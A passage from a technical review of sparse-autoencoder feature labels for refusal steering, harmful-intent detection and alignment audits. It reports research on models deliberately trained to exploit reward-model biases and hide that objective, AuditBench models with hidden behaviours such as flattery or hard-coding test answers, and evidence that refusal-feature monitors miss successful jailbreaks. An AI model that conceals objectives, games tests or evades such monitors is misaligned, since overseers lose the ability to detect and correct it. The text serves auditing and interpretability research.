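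A language model then labelled the features that recurred across categories. The labels concerned harmful requests, illicit content, disinformation and instructions that break a policy. They described the request, even though the features fire just before a refusal. These labels may be right, since the comparison, like Arditi and colleagues' data, mixes harm with refusal. Whether or not they are right, a search for "refusal" could miss these features.

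Several features also received different labels depending on the texts given to the labelling model. They seemed to be about harm with prompts from one dataset, and about the limits of what a model can do with prompts from another. A public dictionary with one label per feature would show only one of these interpretations, depending on the texts used for labelling.

Joad and colleagues tested steering on 200 prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the benign ones. With the difference-in-means directions, Gemma 2 9B refused 92–100% of harmful prompts and 93–100% of benign ones. With the ten-feature directions, it refused 71–100% and 65–100%. Neither method made the model much better at deciding what to refuse. It decided correctly on 50% of prompts without steering and on at most 56% with it. Most directions would look alike at such high steering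 strengths, but refusals of harmful and benign prompts also rose together as the strength increased. Random features had a much weaker effect.

Steering with the features made Llama's refusal decisions worse. In 10 of the 11 categories, it refused more of the benign prompts than of the harmful ones. With features chosen from requests for help with crimes, it refused 98% of benign prompts and only 59% of harmful ones. Joad and colleagues list Llama 3 as the model and Llama 3.1 as the source of the dictionary. A mismatch between the model and the dictionary may have contributed, although they say the two match.

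The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced. Directions derived from requests that treat the model as a person led it to stress that it is not human, while those derived from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. A label such as "AI disclaimers" might accurately describe one of these styles even though steering with the feature would raise refusals in general.

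Style may also partly explain why features found in a single refusal succeed. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, adapted O'Brien and colleagues' method to Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They wrote a request for help with hacking and a refusal that begins "I'm sorry", then looked for features that fired often and strongly on the refusal. They report that selected features steer the models towards refusal. But they count any response containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, so a feature that only made the model apologise before answering would also pass their test.

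*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence that such features can represent phrasing. It breaks a refusal direction down into features for hedging, official language, politeness, apology and opening words. The opening-words feature mainly makes forms of "as" more likely, presumably as in "As an AI". It fired on every refusal but also on 49% of wrong answers, so in an equal mix of the two, about a third of its firings would be on wrong answers.

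If refusal consists of several features, steering with one of them may be too weak or may need a harmful strength. *REINS* (2026), which proposes a newer way to strengthen refusal with SAE features, argues that changing one feature is too small an edit for a signal spread across layers. It includes a baseline credited to O'Brien and colleagues, but this baseline ranks features by how much they differ between harmful and harmless prompts, while the original method started from one refusal. A poor score for the baseline would therefore be weak evidence about feature 22373.

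### Detecting harmful intent

O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a classifier is unsure about a prompt, so that most safe requests would be answered without steering. That requires a good detector of harmful requests. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features could provide one.

They defined harmful intent by the request, whether or not the model refused it. For training, they used harmful prompts from HarmBench, some with jailbreaks added, and harmless prompts from Alpaca. They also made harmless prompts out of harmful text, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The final test was out of distribution, meaning that it used different datasets, jailbreaks and harmless tasks from those in training. One such task was repeating the text in capitals.

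At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 out of distribution. The best single SAE features did much worse and could not fit even the training data. Training the SAE further on chat text closed about half of the gap. The best feature then sometimes came close to the probe out of distribution but never matched it.

The researchers chose these features by example, so bad labels can't explain the result. In AxBench, choosing by example had closed most of the gap in detection. Harmful intent is probably harder to detect with a single feature than AxBench's concepts are, because the test includes harmful requests that look innocent and innocent requests that contain harmful text.

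Combining several features helped on familiar data, where a probe using roughly 5 to 20 features came close to the linear probe. But it lost more accuracy than the linear probe on the new data. Smith and colleagues had expected it to lose less, because they thought a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

Part of the problem is that the dictionary has no features for some of the information that helps with new kinds of prompt. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored about 0.002 lower than the original probe on familiar data, but 0.048 lower out of distribution.

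After these and other negative results, the DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority. In a discussion of the post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts. Neel Nanda of DeepMind answered that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap implied the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Another commenter suggested that a model may have its own concept of harm, close but not identical to the one in the datasets, and that a feature could represent the model's concept faithfully.

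Marks's objection limits what we can conclude from the result about SAEs in general. It matters less to an analyst who wants to detect harmful requests and has examples of them, because the probe works better and doesn't need a dictionary.

Yeo and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They trained one probe on the original activations and another on just their refusal features, using plainly worded harmful and harmless prompts. They tested both probes on plainly worded harmful prompts and on disguised ones that the model had answered. The probe on refusal features averaged 0.86 on Gemma and 0.75 on Llama, compared with 0.68 and 0.51 for the probe on the original activations.

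The apparent contradiction comes from different definitions of a correct answer. Yeo and colleagues counted "harmless" as correct for the disguised requests, because the model had not refused them. For DeepMind's purpose, the correct answer would be "harmful". On Llama, the ordinary probe got 97% of the plain requests and 3% of the disguised ones right by Yeo and colleagues' definition. By DeepMind's, it would get 97% of both right, while the refusal-feature probe would get 83% of the plain requests and 34% of the disguised ones. The ordinary probe tracks whether the request is harmful, but the refusal features track whether the model will refuse, so monitoring for misuse with a feature labelled "refusal" would miss many of the successful jailbreaks.

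Smith and colleagues did find one good use for interpretable features, which was to reveal a flaw in their original datasets. One of the best features for separating the datasets seemed to represent question marks. Only the harmless data contained questions, so they corrected the datasets, which made the comparison fairer for every method. But this use may not require SAEs either. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without SAEs were about as good at exposing such accidental patterns.

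### Refusing when the model does not know

A model may also decline a question because it doesn't know the answer. It is well calibrated in this sense if it declines when it lacks the knowledge and answers otherwise. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, an ICML 2026 study, looked for features in Qwen3.6-27B that distinguish known entities, such as a famous person, from unknown ones, such as an invented person.

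| Detector | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best single SAE feature | 0.814 | 0.731–0.898 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.859 | not given |
| Logistic probe | 0.887 | 0.823–0.941 |

The study reports that the feature is statistically indistinguishable from the other two detectors, but the intervals are wide enough that the test could easily have missed a real difference. The probe also scored higher than the feature, as in DeepMind's experiment. Still, 0.814 is a respectable score for one feature, and much closer to the probe's score than a single feature came on harmful intent. This feature was also chosen using examples, so its score shows how well a feature in the dictionary can do, not how well one found by searching the labels for "unknown entity" would do.

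Steering with the single feature had no effect on refusal calibration, and a more accurate label would not have changed that.

When the researchers induced hallucinations by removing 200 features together, wrong answers on entities classed as known rose from 62% to 77% and correct ones fell from 8% to zero. The initial 8% is surprisingly low for entities the model supposedly knew. Recognising a name is evidently different from knowing the fact asked about, so a feature for familiar names might be a poor guide to when the model should decline, even if steering with it worked.

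## Label search in audits of models with hidden objectives

Auditing is probably the best use for feature labels, because a label only has to suggest something worth checking. An auditor who sees a label about chocolate recipes can ask the model for a recipe, and a misleading label wastes little more than time. Detecting lies or steering refusals is more demanding because it relies on the feature alone. Researchers have tested the use of labels in audits on models that they had deliberately given a hidden objective.

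### A model that exploits its reward model

Companies often train chat models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters. If the scores contain systematic mistakes, the chat model can learn to exploit them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit such mistakes deliberately and to hide that it was doing so.

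*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model and describes its training. The model was first trained on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study that lists 52 supposed biases of reward models. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others are harmful, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases without admitting it. One of the invented biases is that reward models give very low scores to answers that blame odd behaviour on flawed training, so hiding the objective is part of the objective.

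Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had learned, and three of them found the hidden objective. To succeed, a team had to identify the single objective behind all the odd behaviours, not just notice one of them, such as adding chocolate to an omelette recipe.

### What the SAE added to the original audit

Marks and colleagues used an SAE trained on the synthetic documents. A feature for reward-model bias would therefore fire on passages that state the secret outright, and a labelling model would very likely label it correctly. Features for lying don't have such explicit passages to make them easy to label.

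In the audit's SAE analysis, the analysts selected features by their activations on the token that opens the assistant's reply, and then had to interpret them. This is closer to Neuronpedia's search by inference than to searching feature labels for "hidden goal".

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' work, says that the earlier interpretability tools worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. Experiments with automated auditors support this. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues gave the same game to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its features. The agent won 13% of the time, or 42% when the researchers ran many copies and combined the copies' findings. These rates may be too high, because the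 researchers also used the game to develop the agent.

One example shows a good use of interpretability in an audit. The agent used it to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. The agent's conclusion depended on the model's answers, so it would hold even if the clue from interpretability had been inaccurate.

Bricken and colleagues call interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data key to winning the auditing game. However, the agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the synthetic documents and failed with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the first SAE may just be a complicated way to search the training data for incriminating documents.

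A team with access to the training data could probably have won without an SAE. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a newer agent only the pretraining data to search, it often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. The agent did worse when it could also search the data from later training, because it expected the problem to be there and mostly searched that data instead. A feature label could have redirected it to the pretraining data, but the SAE in this experiment was not trained on the synthetic documents and did not help.

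Sampling the model in unusual ways could also reveal the secret. One method gave the model an unfinished text about the assistant's strange behaviour and let it explain the cause. In the original study, this revealed information about reward-model biases in 11.4% of samples. At that rate, there is a 91% chance that at least one of 20 independent samples would reveal such information. Another method, which made the model write the user's next message, worked in only 1.2% of samples.

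### Feature 30277 in the open replication

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents, then trained it to prefer answers that exploit the biases and to resist questions about its objective. After this training, the two sampling methods almost never revealed the objective, so an SAE could help more than in the original game.

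They used Goodfire's public dictionary, which had not been trained on the documents. They added up each feature's activations on the token that opens the assistant's reply, across all the prompts in their preference data, and then examined the 20 features with the highest totals.

Feature 30277 fired when the model added a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal places, recommended films or urged the user to vote, all of which are among the invented biases. It also fired on the synthetic documents, including mentions of the Oxford study. The model had apparently connected these unrelated behaviors with the documents that describe them.

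A label search would probably have missed this feature. In the original Llama, it fires mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, and sometimes on text about machine learning. Labels in a public dictionary are based on the original model, so an accurate one would probably mention science or technology. It can't reflect the feature's new role in the retrained model. This problem affects any audit that applies an existing dictionary to a model after further training.

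The researchers also knew the biases when they picked the feature. Someone who did not would have seen a feature that fires on populations, decimals and films, and might have dismissed it as noise. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

### Features that separate concealment from confession

An independent researcher later used the replication to look for features that distinguish hiding the objective from admitting it. The researcher used 3,573 prompts, each with one response that hides the objective and one that admits it, ran each response through the model without its prompt, and averaged the activations at layer 50 over the response. The researcher then compared all 65,536 features, selected some by their difference in activation, and described them only afterwards.

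To allow for chance differences, the researcher used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold by the number of tests. Here this gives

$$\frac{0.05}{65{,}536} \approx 7.6\times10^{-7}$$

The researcher reports that 43 features passed. At least one of those listed has a p-value of $4.5\times10^{-6}$, which misses the threshold, so the count may need correcting.

The descriptions of these features have little in common with what an analyst would search for. One feature fires on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model, I'm designed to…". Another fires on replies that praise the question and then avoid it. A search for "concealment" would probably miss the first, and a model without a hidden objective could use the same phrases.

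A comparison with the original Llama, which has no hidden objective, supports this doubt. For the feature that responds to praise, the difference between the two kinds of response was 0.040 in the retrained model and 0.020 in the original. About half of the difference therefore occurs without a hidden objective and probably comes from the wording. Another feature showed a difference of 0.017 in the retrained model and almost none in the original, so that difference is more likely to come from the retraining. The retrained model had also learned from these pairs, so a test on new conversations would be more convincing.

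### Feature labels against plain questioning

An audit of one planted secret can't show how useful feature labels are in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russian interests or opposing AI regulation. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Each model then learned not to confess, by one of two methods.

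The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model, and in most configurations it had one additional tool. At the end of a run it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if one of them described the hidden behaviour. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

The SAE tool returned stored labels of the features that fired most strongly on 50 fixed, general prompts. Before the tool returned them, another model removed labels about syntax and dropped tokens whose active features had no common theme. The agent could not search for a word or choose a text. The tool therefore used labels to describe the features, but not to select them.

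| Tool added to chat | What the agent receives | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | the model's continuations of many varied texts | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | messages that the model writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | replies that start with words chosen for the model | 51.6% |
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Honesty steering | a normal reply and one steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

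"Scaffolded" means another model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts for the agent and returned all the results. The SAE tool gave little benefit over plain chat on any type of model. So auditors did much better with more varied questions than with feature labels, and asking questions requires no access to the model's activations.

The labels' clearest success was with a model that opposes AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. The tool showed groups of features with labels such as "AI governance and oversight" and "regulatory frameworks". The agent then asked the model about AI policy until it revealed a bias against regulation. Label-based auditing should work this way, with the agent using labels to choose a subject and then questioning the model for evidence.

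Even on this model, scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion did better than the labels, each finding the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs. The example also overstates how well the SAE tool works, because this model was one of the 12 on which the researchers had tuned their tools. If the tool had no effect, a gain this large would still occur by chance on a given model a little under 1% of the time, and on at least one of 56 models about a third of the time.

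In another case, the agent failed even though the labels identified the right subject. The model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE tool returned the label "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. A label about programming problems doesn't tell an auditor how the model behaves on them. The subject was a better clue in the regulation case, because asking for the model's views on regulation was the right test.

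The benchmark may still underestimate what features can do. Many of the behaviours appear only in particular contexts, so 50 general prompts may never trigger them. An agent that could inspect features on its own prompts, as in the original game, might do better. The dictionary also came from the original Llama, so its labels may no longer be accurate for the retrained models. However, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues found that agents often struggled to pick out useful evidence from a tool's output, and a longer list of labels could make that worse.

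Simple steering directions had mixed results. The honesty direction was the difference between the model's activations on one honest and one deceptive answer. Steering with it often made the model admit to faults it did not have, and the agent then investigated those faults. A second direction, computed from a few pairs of replies, one beginning with a confession and the other ordinary, beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. It was one of the two best tools that use the model's internals, and in this benchmark it was more useful than thousands of labelled features.

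### Describing an activation without stored labels

A dictionary can only return the features it has, with the labels they received earlier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid both limits with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which write a new description for each activation vector. An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ and writes a short text $z$. The reconstructor reads only this text and tries to recover the vector. Training reduces the average squared error

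$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \mathbf{h} - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The method is like an SAE with text in place of the list of active features. The researchers measure its quality by the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2\right]}$$

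which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the mean vector $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ and 1 if it is perfect. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude, which gave the verbaliser a readable style to start from.

An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audited the model from the original auditing game with and without an NLA. The NLA and a comparison SAE were trained on general text that did not include the Oxford documents. According to Anthropic, the agent found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of runs when it had an NLA but no access to the model's training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the general idea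 of reward-model bias. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA described this as an instance of known reward-model biases.

The agent still failed in at least 85% of runs. Two features of the set-up may also have helped the NLA. The researchers changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the earlier rules gave too little. The verbaliser also started as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned about the Oxford study. It might therefore mention the study when an activation contains signs of chocolate in a recipe, even if the activation contains nothing about reward models. However, NLAs for a later layer often mentioned specific biases but not reward models. This is evidence against that explanation, because a verbaliser relying on what it had already learned could have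 made the same connection there. Running the NLA on activations from a model without the hidden objective would be a more direct test.

NLA descriptions can contain false details. In one example, the model had read only the first line of a rhyme about a carrot, but the description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. The researchers call these confabulations and found that they occur at a substantial rate that stays about the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more often true than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Removing a true claim from a description tended to harm the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims.

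These checks cover only the parts of an NLA description about the input text, which anyone can read. Analysts have no such text to compare with a description of the model's motives. A stored label has a similar weakness, but analysts can test it once on many texts and reuse the result, whereas every NLA description is new.

NLAs are therefore also most useful for suggesting hypotheses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. NLA descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, even before anything in the question hinted at this. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They didn't have to guess a search term in advance. However, each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so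 running an NLA on every token of a long conversation is impractical.
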